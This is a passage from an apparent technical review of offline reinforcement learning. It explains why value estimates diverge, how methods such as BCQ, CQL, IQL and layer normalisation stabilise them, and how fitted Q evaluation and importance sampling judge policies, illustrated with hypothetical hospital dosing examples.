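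With an IQL critic on a two-cube task, success also depended on the number of proposed actions, rising from 5 per cent with one to 77 per cent with four, then falling to 62 per cent with 32. Lin and colleagues attribute such declines to unusual actions that the critic overvalues. If 2 per cent of proposals were such actions, 8 per cent of decisions with four proposals would include at least one, compared with 48 per cent of decisions with 32. Offering the critic only a few plausible actions avoids many of its errors, but does not correct its value estimates.

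### Small gaps in long tasks

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) later found stronger evidence that value errors limit performance. They tested standard batch algorithms on difficult robot tasks with up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount. None solved all the tasks, and larger networks did not fix this. They suspected the cause was errors building up over long sequences of bootstrapped estimates.

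One test of this used a task that works like a combination lock, with up to 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The right action moves the program one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the program reaches the end. The data covered all the states and actions evenly, so missing records could not explain a failure.

Ordinary DQN and a version that adds up 64 real rewards before using an estimate had similar temporal-difference errors. But ordinary DQN had much larger errors in its values, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. The value errors were largest far from the end.

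This is so damaging partly because the condition for a correct choice is hardest to meet at the start of the lock, where the gap in value between the right and wrong actions is smallest and the errors are largest. In the first of 4,096 states, the right action is worth about −4,095, and the wrong action is worth only 1 less because it wastes a single step. Near the end, a wrong action wastes thousands of steps.

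### Which claims about divergence survive

Diverging values do not always ruin a policy, since some Atari runs had good scores with value estimates around 1,000. The way a policy uses value estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves, so blaming the estimates for most failures in batch learning goes too far.

An estimate above the value ceiling is wrong, however well the policy performs. Divergence also makes the estimates less likely to rank actions correctly, because larger errors must be more similar across actions, relative to their size, to preserve the ranking. Policies that imitate the records or choose from a few plausible actions are less vulnerable to this, but they can also fail when the ranking is wrong.

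All the evidence that policies can do well with inaccurate values comes from running those policies in simulators. Researchers concluded from the good scores that the values ranked the actions well enough. A hospital with only its records cannot score a new policy this way. If the estimates for two doses reach 1,010 and 1,008, it cannot tell whether the first dose is better or just has the larger error.

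## What keeps value estimates stable, and is stability enough?

Several kinds of methods can keep value estimates stable, and some greatly raise scores when data are scarce. But stable estimates don't guarantee a good policy. They can be far too low or rank actions wrongly, and a policy built on them may do little more than copy what staff already do.

Runaway growth requires a feedback loop in which an overestimate for an action poorly covered by the data enters a training target and raises later targets. A method can break the loop by restricting which actions or states supply targets, lowering doubtful estimates, leaving unseen actions out of training, or changing how the network learns.

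### Restricting the actions

Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) keeps rare actions out of the targets. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced a version for short lists of actions alongside their Atari benchmark. It chooses an action as follows:

1. A cloning network estimates how often the behaviour policy takes each action in the current state.
2. The program divides each of these probabilities by the largest one.
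3. It discards every action whose ratio is not above a threshold, τ.
4. Among the remaining actions, it picks the one with the highest Q-value.

The program follows these steps both when it calculates a target and when it acts. Apart from this restriction, the algorithm is close to DQN. Fujimoto and colleagues set τ to 0.3 for Atari, which would have this effect for a patient on the ward:

| Dose | Probability in the records | Ratio to the most common dose | Q-value | Does BCQ keep it? |
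|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.60 | 1.00 | 4 | Yes |
| Small increase | 0.30 | 0.50 | 5 | Yes |
| Decrease | 0.08 | 0.13 | 9 | No |
| Maximum rate | 0.02 | 0.03 | 40 | No |

Q-learning picks the maximum rate because 40 is the highest estimate. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the target for the previous dose is 40.6. BCQ picks the small increase, which gives a target of 5.95. If the 40 is an extrapolation error, BCQ has stopped it from spreading to other estimates.

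The restriction can also exclude good doses, because no threshold can separate a rare good dose from an equally rare bad one. Decreasing the dose might really be worth 9, but BCQ would consider it only with a threshold below 0.13. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold close to 1 leaves only the staff's most common dose.

With ratios, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of options. If staff chose equally often among ten doses, each would have a probability of 0.10, and a fixed cut-off of 0.3 would discard them all. Their ratios are all 1, so BCQ keeps all ten.

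An infusion pump has too many possible rates to list. The original BCQ therefore trains a network to generate rates that the staff might have set, adjusts each one within a small range, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. BEAR instead trains an actor and limits how far its action distribution may differ from that of the generated actions. Kim and Lee's algorithm also generates candidate actions, but trains the generator to tell recorded actions apart from actions at right angles to them.

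### Restricting the states as well

A dose can be common for a given chart even though the chart is rare. Suppose only 2 of 10,000 recorded transitions involve an unusual chart, and the staff chose the maximum rate both times. BCQ allows that rate because its estimated probability for this chart is close to 1. If both patients happened to recover, bootstrapping can spread the resulting high estimate to every state that leads to that chart.

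Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, filter states and actions together. Let μ(s, a) be the estimated share of the records with that state and action, and b a threshold. The filter ζ(s, a) is 1 if μ(s, a) is at least b, and 0 otherwise. The target becomes

r + γ max ζ(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

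If b is 10 in 10,000, the maximum rate for the unusual chart fails the test and counts as 0 in the target.

Counting a filtered-out action's value as 0 is cautious only if returns can't be negative, which Liu and colleagues assume. If a patient's death gives a reward of −1, a value of 0 could be higher than the true value of a dangerous dose, so the filter would need to use the lowest possible return instead.

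In small test problems, Liu and colleagues found that more data could at first make earlier algorithms perform worse. As the data set grew, rare events began to appear, and the algorithms bootstrapped from them. Only very large data sets contained enough examples to correct the resulting errors.

Another test of the state filter used Hopper-v3, a version of the hopping robot task. The data were 100,000 transitions from a nearly optimal policy that took a random action 30 per cent of the time and otherwise added noise to its choice. BCQ reached a better policy than DDPG or behaviour cloning, but lost it as training continued. Adding the filter to BCQ prevented this collapse. The filter blocked bootstrapping from states that looked less typical than about 98 per cent of the recorded ones.

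The two versions of BCQ differed only in the filter, so this result is good evidence that states with little data contributed to the collapse. But it comes from a single task with five random seeds.

Liu and colleagues also prove that their method finds a policy close to the best of those that rarely leave the well-covered states and actions. The proof requires, among other things, a good estimate of μ. The error bound for one version of the method grows with 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million when γ is 0.99, so the bound is of little use for predicting how a policy would do on a particular ward.

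The threshold must also be chosen carefully. In pole-balancing tests, Liu and colleagues report results for the best of several thresholds, but finding the best one normally means running the policies. As a check that needs only the records, they suggest calculating how often the policy's chosen action passes the filter. If it rarely does, the threshold is probably too high.

### Pushing estimates down

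Conservative Q-learning (CQL) allows unfamiliar actions into the targets but lowers their estimates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. For a recorded state s and action a, a common version of the loss is

α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ [ Q(s, a) − target ]²

The sum runs over all possible actions a′, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The term log Σ exp Q is a smooth version of the maximum. For the four doses in the table, it is almost exactly 40, and the average Q-value of the doses the staff gave is 5.42, so the average penalty is about 34.6α. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the estimate for the maximum rate and raising the other three, especially the one for holding the dose.

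Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high, particularly for common actions, since the penalty raises those. A simpler version that only pushes estimates down gives a lower bound for every action, but its estimates are lower than necessary. The main proofs are for values stored in a table, with extensions to linear estimates and some neural networks.

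The same theory gives the size of the underestimate in a simple case. Suppose that the program uses a table, has no sampling error and evaluates a policy that always chooses a dose with recorded probability p. If p is the same in every state, the estimate is too low by

α (1/p − 1) / (1 − γ)

With α at 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the estimate is too low by 6.7 for always holding the dose, 23 for always making a small increase, 115 for always decreasing the dose, and 490 for always choosing the maximum rate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, true values must lie between 0 and 100, so the last two estimates would be impossible because they would be negative. They would still be stable, because repeated updates converge to them.

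Penalising departures from the records is a problem when the records are poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested CQL on mixtures of expert and random data for two simulated robots. Performance fell as the share of random data rose, probably because the expert's actions became rarer and CQL therefore penalised them more heavily.

With more data, a smaller α is enough to guarantee a lower bound. But the required α also depends on how noisy the rewards and transitions are, and a hospital would not know that exactly. A flat curve does not show whether α is large enough for the bound to hold, or so large that the estimates are useless.

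### Leaving unseen actions out of training

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unseen actions (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*). It estimates how good the better recorded doses are in each state, instead of taking a maximum over every possible dose.

The program learns a state value, V(s), by minimising the average over recorded actions of

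w [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ]²

The weight w is τ when the Q-value is above V(s) and 1 − τ otherwise. (This τ is unrelated to BCQ's threshold.) The result is called an expectile. At τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the largest Q-value among the recorded actions. IQL then trains Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), which contains no estimate for an unseen action.

Kostrikov and colleagues learn V separately so that IQL doesn't overvalue a dose because of lucky outcomes. If a dose leads half the time to a state worth 60 and half the time to one worth 40, the average value of the next state is 50. Taking a high expectile of the targets directly would give an estimate closer to 60. IQL averages over what happens to the patient after a dose and applies the expectile only to the choice of dose.

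An even simpler approach learns the value of the staff's own policy and improves on it once. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, call this behaviour value estimation. Each target uses the action the staff took next. After training, the new policy picks the action with the highest estimate. A wrong estimate for an unseen action can still distort this final choice, but it never enters a target.

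The four doses from the earlier table give very different targets under these methods:

| Method | Value used for the next state | Target with a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 40 | 40.6 |
| BCQ, threshold 0.3 | 5 | 5.95 |
| IQL, τ = 0.7 | 6.57 | 7.50 |
| IQL, τ = 0.9 | 10.19 | 11.09 |
| Behaviour value estimation, on average | 5.42 | 6.37 |

IQL still gives some weight to the maximum rate, because 2 per cent of the records contain it. If its estimated value of 40 reflects a few lucky patients, the error enters the target, though much less than under Q-learning. The error can also affect the policy, which imitates the recorded actions and weights each by exp[β(Q − V)]. With τ at 0.9 and β at 0.1, the policy would choose the maximum rate in about 41 per cent of its decisions, compared with 2 per cent for the staff.

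Leaving out unseen actions doesn't guarantee convergence either. The two-state example diverged even though it involved no choice of action. IQL also needs tuning. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found five implementation changes that each lowered IQL's total return by 14 to 17 per cent, including setting τ too high and leaving out reward normalisation.

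### Changing the network

Layer normalisation changes how a network generalises, which is the link in the loop that Yue and colleagues call self-excitation. For each input, it subtracts the average of the signals in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. Signals of 1, 2 and 6 become about −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. Signals of 10, 20 and 60 become the same three values, so the network's output can't keep growing linearly as a dose moves away from the recorded ones.

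To test this on scarce data, Yue and colleagues kept a random 1 per cent of the transitions in nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running. Value estimates diverged for every algorithm they tested, including those that constrained the policy or used conservative estimates. Total scores over the nine tasks were only about 50 to 150 points, while expert performance on all nine would total 900.

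Adding layer normalisation to the critic raised CQL's total from about 50 to 300 points and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. These are large gains from a small change, but 300 points is only a third of the expert total. Layer normalisation made little difference when the critic was trained on all the data.

Layer normalisation also helped in the maze tasks where Diffusion-QL's estimates had diverged. The estimates converged, and performance lasted even with a weak pull towards the recorded actions. Across six mazes, the success rate over the last ten checkpoints averaged 80.8 per cent, compared with 29.6 per cent for the original algorithm.

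Other common ways of regularising a network did not work as well. Yue and colleagues compared them on one set of walking data, using an algorithm without a slowly moving target network:

- **Weight decay**, which keeps shrinking the parameters, did not stop the divergence.
- **Dropout**, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not stop it either.
- **Weight normalisation**, which controls the size of the weights separately from their direction, reduced it.
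- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales signals using averages over a batch of inputs, led to large swings in the estimates.

Weight decay can make a network's straight-line extrapolation less steep, but the line still has no limit. This may be why it failed.

The effect of batch normalisation seems to depend on how it is implemented. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) tested two ways of applying it in one step of training. Calculating the averages from each small batch made the value estimates much less accurate and lowered performance. Using stored averages gave stable training and better performance than the baseline.

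*A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescales the loss without changing the network. It subtracts the average estimate from both the estimates and their targets, then divides by the typical distance from that average. As a result, a tenfold increase in the spread of the estimates no longer makes updates much larger. But this scaling cannot reverse the direction of an update, so it does not by itself remove what makes the estimates grow.

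### Changing the optimizer, or dropping bootstrapping

AdamO, a modified optimizer by Qiao and colleagues, nudges the critic's weight matrices towards ones that rotate signals without stretching them. It applies this correction separately from the Adam step, which would otherwise mix it into Adam's running averages of past gradients. It also limits how far the correction can work against the main task.

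AdamO's results are more mixed outside the walking and running data. The table gives average scores for four algorithms on eight mazes and eight robot-hand data sets:

| Algorithm | Mazes, Adam | Mazes, AdamO | Robot hand, Adam | Robot hand, AdamO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 15.0 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 20.9 |
| IQL | 48.1 | 54.6 | 17.0 | 23.5 |
| ReBRAC | 59.8 | 64.6 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| PARS | 70.6 | 73.7 | 25.1 | 26.2 |

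PARS, from 2025, lowers value estimates for actions far outside the recorded range and scales up the rewards. It had the highest average maze score with either optimizer. With ordinary Adam, its average was more than twice that of TD3+BC with AdamO, so the choice of algorithm mattered more here than the choice of optimizer. AdamO lowered PARS's score in two of the eight mazes.

A more radical solution is to remove bootstrapping. In *Point-wise Q-value maximization for converging Q-learning in continuous state-spaces* (2026), Wissmann, Hein and colleagues calculated targets by running each policy inside a model of the environment and adding up the rewards. They tested this on balancing a pole on a cart, using 20,000 transitions from a random policy. The model used the simulator's own equations, so it had no errors.

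Even then, training was unstable. The targets were the true values of the previous policy, but the network could not fit the sharp jumps in value between similar states. Small errors in the fit sometimes produced a much worse policy in the next round, and the next targets reflected that policy's poor returns. Wissmann and colleagues fixed this by using the highest target from any round so far for each recorded transition, so the targets could only rise, and they converged.

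In these tests, the average target was also a good indicator of how often a policy kept the pole balanced, while the network's error on held-back data was not. Choosing the policy with the highest average target always gave an optimal one. This would be very useful in batch learning if it also worked with a model learned from records. But such a model makes mistakes, and taking the highest value over many rounds would tend to preserve the most optimistic mistakes.

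### Stable estimates, poor policies

Value estimates can be stable without being informative. A network that outputs 50 for every chart and dose has a flat curve, stays below a ceiling of 100 and gives the same estimates with every random seed, but it doesn't show which dose is better. Training can produce a similar result. Qiao and colleagues describe runs in which the critic's errors grew rapidly and then stayed nearly constant, with poor performance. The later part of such a curve could look like successful convergence.

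Restricting a policy can also stabilize value estimates while limiting improvement. On most of the nine Atari games, BCQ had stable estimates but only matched how the policy that generated the data played without noise. Matching good play despite noisy records is useful, but a hospital that already knows its staff's usual doses would gain little from a program that mostly reproduces them.

Gulcehre and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring how far the estimates exceeded the returns that the policies actually earned on Atari. Behaviour value estimation overestimated far less than double DQN did. Yet with the full data sets, the two methods had similar median scores on the nine games compared. With much smaller samples of the data, behaviour value estimation scored considerably higher.

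Better estimates seem to have helped mainly when the errors in the alternative were large enough to change the policy's choices. The largest gain in scores on the full data came from an extra penalty that ranked recorded actions from successful episodes above other actions. This fits the finding that the order of the estimates can matter more than their size.

Monte Carlo targets rule out this kind of runaway growth altogether, but the policies that Gulcehre and colleagues trained with them performed poorly.

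Improving on the staff's policy only once has a similar weakness. It was enough for many Atari games, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that such methods did very poorly on harder tasks, such as mazes where a good route has to combine pieces of several recorded ones. Repeated bootstrapping can combine those pieces, but it also gives errors more chances to build up. A method can therefore be stable because it omits the step that makes batch learning most useful.

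Choosing a design only for its stability could also rule out the best policies. In the large Atari survey by van Hasselt and colleagues, larger networks passed the value ceiling more often under plain Q-learning, but scored higher. Size can strongly affect stability, as in the walking-robot experiments by Bu and colleagues. At 16 updates per new transition, all ten runs with wide networks and large training batches exceeded a limit on the estimates or the loss. None of the 24 runs with standard networks and smaller batches did, although they ran longer.

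Those experiments used online training. Layer normalisation kept the wide networks within the limits but also lowered their returns. On a four-legged robot, 21 of 32 wide-network runs stayed within the limits for all 80,000 steps, though their estimates were still growing. None of the 32 reached a positive return.

### What stability is needed for

A policy can sometimes score well even when its value estimates diverge, but the estimates must be stable to be useful as forecasts. If the average estimate is 40 after 500,000 training steps and 400 after a million, the forecast depends on when training stopped.

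Stability also makes it less important when training stops. Across the six mazes, Diffusion-QL's average success rate was 45.8 points lower over the last ten checkpoints than at the best ones. With layer normalisation, the gap was 6.6 points (80.8 per cent against 87.4). Finding the best checkpoint requires running the policy, so the smaller gap would greatly help anyone who has only records.

But the 80.8 came from running the policies in a simulator. Neither the shape of a value curve nor a guarantee that the estimates converge could have provided it. Liu and colleagues, who had proved guarantees for their own method, warned in 2020 that no batch algorithm reliably stopped at a good policy or gave a precise range for its expected performance.

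Stable estimates can even rank the wrong policy higher. Suppose that always holding the dose has a true value of 40 and always making a small increase has a true value of 50. Under the simple CQL formula with α at 0.1, their estimates settle at 33.3 and 26.7. Both estimates are stable and valid lower bounds, but choosing the higher one would mean always holding the dose, which is worth 10 less.

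## How can a policy be judged before anyone is exposed to it?

A hospital can estimate a new policy's return from its existing records, using methods that do not rely on the learner's own value estimates. In simulators, where researchers can check the estimates, the best of these methods often rank policies well. They are less reliable at predicting how much a policy will gain, especially if it often departs from what the staff did.

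### Why the learner's own estimate is a poor judge

Training already produces an estimate of the policy's value, so using it takes no extra work. But training also steers the policy towards doses that the learner overrates, so averaging its estimates over those doses includes errors that are mostly too high.

Choosing the policy with the highest average estimated value makes overestimation worse, because it favours policies whose estimates are high by luck. Testing on patient records held back from training, the usual remedy in prediction problems, helps less here because the outcomes in those records reflect the doses staff chose rather than those the policy would choose.

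Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies on each of several simulated robot tasks, then ran every policy to measure its true value. They used three algorithms that update their value estimates in the same way but train the policy differently. One copies the recorded actions, one copies mainly those with high estimates, and the third, D4PG, trains the policy to choose the actions with the highest estimates, even if they were never recorded. The estimates were too high on every task, most of all for D4PG. On the simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG produced the worst policy, although the estimates ranked it best.

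The estimates did rank policies fairly well when the algorithm kept those policies close to the records. Some researchers still choose policies by these estimates. *From Observation to Intervention*, a 2026 study of when to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, chooses a policy by the critic's average value at the end of training.

The gap between value estimates can be very large in medical data. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used data from 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to train policies for prescribing drugs against blood clots. Across about 450 training runs, the learners' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q evaluation. Fitted Q evaluation can also be wrong, so these ratios measure disagreement rather than error, but a hospital could hardly plan around estimates that differ this much.

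### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a new value estimate for a single policy, which stays fixed throughout. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Set the estimate for every state and action to 0.
2. For each recorded transition, calculate the target r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′). Here π(a′|s′) is the probability that the policy takes action a′ in the next state, and the sum runs over all actions.
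3. Train a network to predict these targets from the recorded states and actions.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new network, until there have been H rounds.
5. Average the policy's estimated value over the states in which the recorded episodes began.

After H rounds the estimate covers H decisions, so a stay with 18 decisions needs 18 rounds.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) differs from fitted Q iteration only in its target, which uses the estimate for the action the policy would choose instead of the highest estimate. In the first worked update on the ward, the target was 50.5 because the highest estimate in the next state was 50, for holding the dose. If the policy being evaluated would lower the dose instead, FQE uses that action's estimate of 42, and the target is 42.58. Because FQE doesn't pick the highest estimate, it avoids one source of overestimation.

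The policy still came from a search for high estimates. When a dose looks good because three of four patients happened to improve, FQE will repeat the mistake if it trains on the same patients. Tang and Wiens therefore split their records, training the policies on one part and judging them on the other.

FQE also bootstraps, so it can diverge. The two-state example with one weight involves no choice of action, so it already amounts to evaluating a fixed policy. Suppose that every step gives a reward of 0.01, the discount is 0.99 and there are equal numbers of records for A and B. Starting from 0, the estimate for A would reach about 176 after 50 rounds of FQE, although no return could exceed 1.

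Paine and colleagues found that longer training rarely harmed FQE, but its estimates eventually diverged for D4PG's policies on a cart-pole task. Tang and Wiens clipped their training targets to the range of possible returns. This keeps value estimates from growing without bound, but it can hide divergence, as can a limit built into the network.

FQE has its own settings, so using it to choose a learner's settings creates a second selection problem. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) points out that there is no apparent reason to expect this problem to be easier than the first.

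*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) describes a tournament for choosing among several value estimates for the same policy. The method multiplies a candidate's temporal-difference error on each held-back transition by the gap between its estimate and a rival's, then averages the results. If a candidate is correct, its errors are due only to chance, so the average is near zero against every rival. The method then subtracts a penalty that depends on the gap, scores each candidate by its worst result, and picks the candidate with the lowest score.

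The tournament needs no further network training, and on Hopper it often chose more accurately than an earlier tournament method. But its guarantees are relative to the best candidate, so if all the candidates are poor, the winner will be too.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses the returns that patients had and gives more weight to stays that the new policy would have made more likely. For each decision, it divides the new policy's probability of the recorded dose by the staff's probability. The weight of a stay is the product of these ratios.

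Suppose that each stay has two decisions and that the staff raise the dose a quarter of the time and otherwise hold it. The new policy raises it three quarters of the time. The ratio is then 3 for each raise and 1/3 for each hold. In 16 typical stays, the results might be:

| Staff's choices | Stays | Survivors | Weight per stay | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise, raise | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
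| Raise, hold | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hold, raise | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hold, hold | 9 | 6 | 1/9 | 1 |

Under the staff's policy, 11 of the 16 patients survived, or 69 per cent. The survivors' weights add up to 9 + 2 + 2 + 0.67 = 13.67, so the estimate for the new policy is 13.67/16, or 85 per cent. But more than half of the weight comes from the one patient whose dose the staff raised twice. If that patient had died, the estimate would have been 29 per cent.

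The effective sample size expresses this weakness as a number of equally weighted stays:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 16² / 87.1 ≈ 2.9

The 16 stays therefore carry about as much information as three. With these probabilities, each decision multiplies the effective share of the records by 3/7. Two decisions leave 18 per cent and six leave 0.6 per cent. After 18 decisions, about 4.2 million recorded stays would carry as much information as one stay under the new policy.

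A policy closer to the staff's loses much less of the effective sample. If the staff raised the dose half the time and the new policy did so 60 per cent of the time, about half of the effective sample would remain after 18 decisions. A policy that always gives the same dose for the same chart is harder to evaluate, because a stay counts only if the staff agreed with the policy every time. With 80 per cent agreement at each decision, only about 180 of 10,000 stays would count.

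To keep more stays, researchers often soften such a policy by letting it take other actions a small share of the time, which Tang and Wiens set at 1 per cent. They also used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of stays (both are 16 in the table) and usually gives steadier estimates. The staff's probabilities are another source of error because a hospital usually has to estimate them from its records.

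Even short episodes can have this problem. The stroke patients in Rhee's study had only two decisions each, yet the effective sample size was 0.21 per cent of the records, equivalent to about 94 of the 44,894 patients. Some treatments were much rarer than others, which made the weights very uneven.

### How well do these methods rank policies?

Tang and Wiens tested the methods on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A policy could choose any combination of antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation, which gave eight possible actions. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death. They trained 96 policies on 10,000 episodes of random treatment, varying the network size, learning rate and training length. They then ranked the policies on another 10,000 episodes and repeated the experiment ten times.

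The table shows how well each ranking matched the true order, which the researchers calculated from the simulator. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Running the policies in a model learned from the records | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust estimate, combining importance sampling and FQE | 0.64 |
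| The learner's own values | Below 0.3 |
| Temporal-difference error | Below 0.3 |

FQE also required the most computation, because it trains a new series of networks for every policy. With 96 policies and 20 rounds each, that makes 1,920 fits. Weighted importance sampling needs only one model of the staff's choices, however many policies there are.

Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using importance sampling to pick a shortlist of policies and FQE to rank only those. A shortlist of 24 needed a quarter as many FQE fits as ranking every policy, and the chosen policy was on average at least as good as the one chosen by FQE alone. The method did less well with only 500 episodes for the evaluation, probably because importance sampling was then too noisy to choose a good shortlist.

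Other experiments favour FQE. Prudencio and colleagues describe a comparison of 33 evaluation methods in which FQE did surprisingly well for such a simple method. In the robot experiments by Paine and colleagues, its rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks for the two algorithms that stayed close to the records. FQE was weakest for D4PG on the humanoid tasks, where the correlation was still low and D4PG's own estimates were also at their worst.

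In the sepsis experiment, the learned model gave nearly every policy a score close to 0 but ranked them reasonably well. A hospital cannot use a ranking alone to estimate the size of the gain, because that requires accurate values.

Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) tested the accuracy of five estimators in *EpiCare*, a simulator of long-term treatment that generates fictional diseases with hidden states, 16 treatments and occasional adverse events. For each of eight diseases, they trained policies on 131,072 episodes from a simulated randomised trial. They then compared the estimates, each made from another 131,072 episodes, with the returns the policies earned when run. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for some of the learning algorithms.

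| Estimator | Behaviour cloning | IQL | DQN | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Importance sampling step by step | 2.3 | 38.3 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Weighted, step by step | 6.7 | 30.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Model that predicts returns directly | 12.3 | 46.9 | 93.5 | 106.4 |

For scale, CQL's policies earned about 79 on one of the diseases. The estimators worked well for behaviour cloning but much less well for the policies that improved on the recorded treatments. Hargrave and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot reliably predict performance, and question the medical research that depends on them.

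The study does not contradict Tang and Wiens, because FQE was not among the five methods it tested and it measured errors in the values, not in the ranking. But the estimates were poor even under better conditions than a hospital's, with data from a randomised trial that had far more patients than a real one would.

### What the records cannot settle

Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, show how much an evaluation can depend on treatments that rarely or never appear in the records. They studied ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from intensive-care records. It estimates a treatment's outcome only if doctors gave that treatment more than 20 times in the same patient state, which is true for 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment. The simulator fills in the rest by a rule.

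The default assumption is that a rare treatment works as well as the average of the common ones, which gives a policy that picks treatments at random an estimated survival rate of 78 per cent. If rare treatments are assumed to lead to death instead, that rate falls to 1 per cent. The rate for the clinicians' own policy falls from 78 to 42 per cent, because they sometimes gave rare treatments too.

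Alif and colleagues suggest reporting a range for a policy's survival rate. Let L be the survival rate if every use of a rare treatment counts as a death, and let p be the chance that the policy uses at least one rare treatment during a stay. If the estimates for the common treatments are right, the true rate must lie between L and L + p. The range is a single value for a policy that never uses rare treatments, because p is 0. For one policy trained with BCQ, L was 0.705 and p was 0.133, so the range was 0.705 to 0.838.

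One policy is certain to beat another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Among pairs in which at least one policy sometimes used a rare treatment, 6.6 per cent passed this test. Assuming that rare treatments are no better than common ones raised the share to 46.3 per cent, but many of those results would change if the assumption were slightly wrong.

The researchers tested the approach on a sepsis simulator, where the correct answers are known. With exact data for the common treatments, none of the 152,237 comparisons that passed was wrong, with or without the assumption. About one in ten was wrong when the researchers had to estimate those data from simulated records, as a hospital would from its own.

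The rewards can make an evaluation misleading even when the records cover every treatment. In Rhee's stroke study, fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimated the learned policy's value to be 0.0069 higher than the doctors'. With a reward that also penalised early worsening, the estimated gain rose to 0.0101, and the chance of a gain that large if there were no real difference appeared to be only 0.0002.

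But the main reward was the patient's disability after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee trained a model to predict the outcome from information available before treatment, and rewarded only the difference from that prediction. With the same correction for early worsening, the gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. The correction may have removed some real benefit, up to 27 per cent by Rhee's cautious estimate. Still, the original result was too fragile to act on, and other evaluators that used the same rewards could have shared the error.

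### What a value curve can add

Value curves take almost no extra work to produce, and they can help decide when to stop training. In *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) track the average Q-value of the recorded actions while training with CQL. If the average rises and then falls, they keep the policy from the peak.

The estimates fall because CQL's penalty pushes down those for the actions the policy prefers. These lower estimates enter the targets, so the estimates for recorded actions eventually fall too. By then the recorded actions tend to have the highest estimates in each state, and the policy moves back towards copying them.

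The researchers tested the rule on a real robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it in a tray. The policy at the peak succeeded in 7 of 9 attempts, and three later policies succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. With so few attempts, the difference between 7 and 4 could be chance, but the rule also chose policies close to the best in simulated tasks. The values stayed steady when the researchers added a method that limits how much detail the network keeps about each state. The policies from the last three checkpoints then each succeeded in 7 or 8 of 9 attempts.

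A policy can fail even when its average estimated value never falls. On another robot, this average kept rising, but the policies failed all 12 attempts at putting a lid on a pot and all 12 at opening a drawer. The warning sign was a large temporal-difference error. In a similar simulated task with 30 steps and rewards of 0 or 1, errors between 1 and 2 per step implied a total error of 30 to 60, more than the range of possible returns. With a larger policy network, the real robot succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer.

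These rules compare stages of training under particular algorithms. They do not estimate a policy's return, so they cannot show whether the policy from the best stage is better than the staff. Value curves are therefore most useful for rejecting a run before anyone spends time on a fuller evaluation. This will sometimes discard a good policy, such as the Atari policies that played well despite impossible value estimates, but a hospital has no safe way to tell which of the rejected policies are good.

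### A sequence of checks

*Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes evaluation as largely inconsistent across studies. The sequence below starts with the checks that take the least effort. The order is a judgement, but there is evidence for most of the steps.

1. **Ceiling and floor.** Compare the largest and smallest value estimates with the possible returns. This step rests on arithmetic, and it applies to FQE as well as to the learner. Whether a few impossible estimates should rule out a whole run is a judgement.

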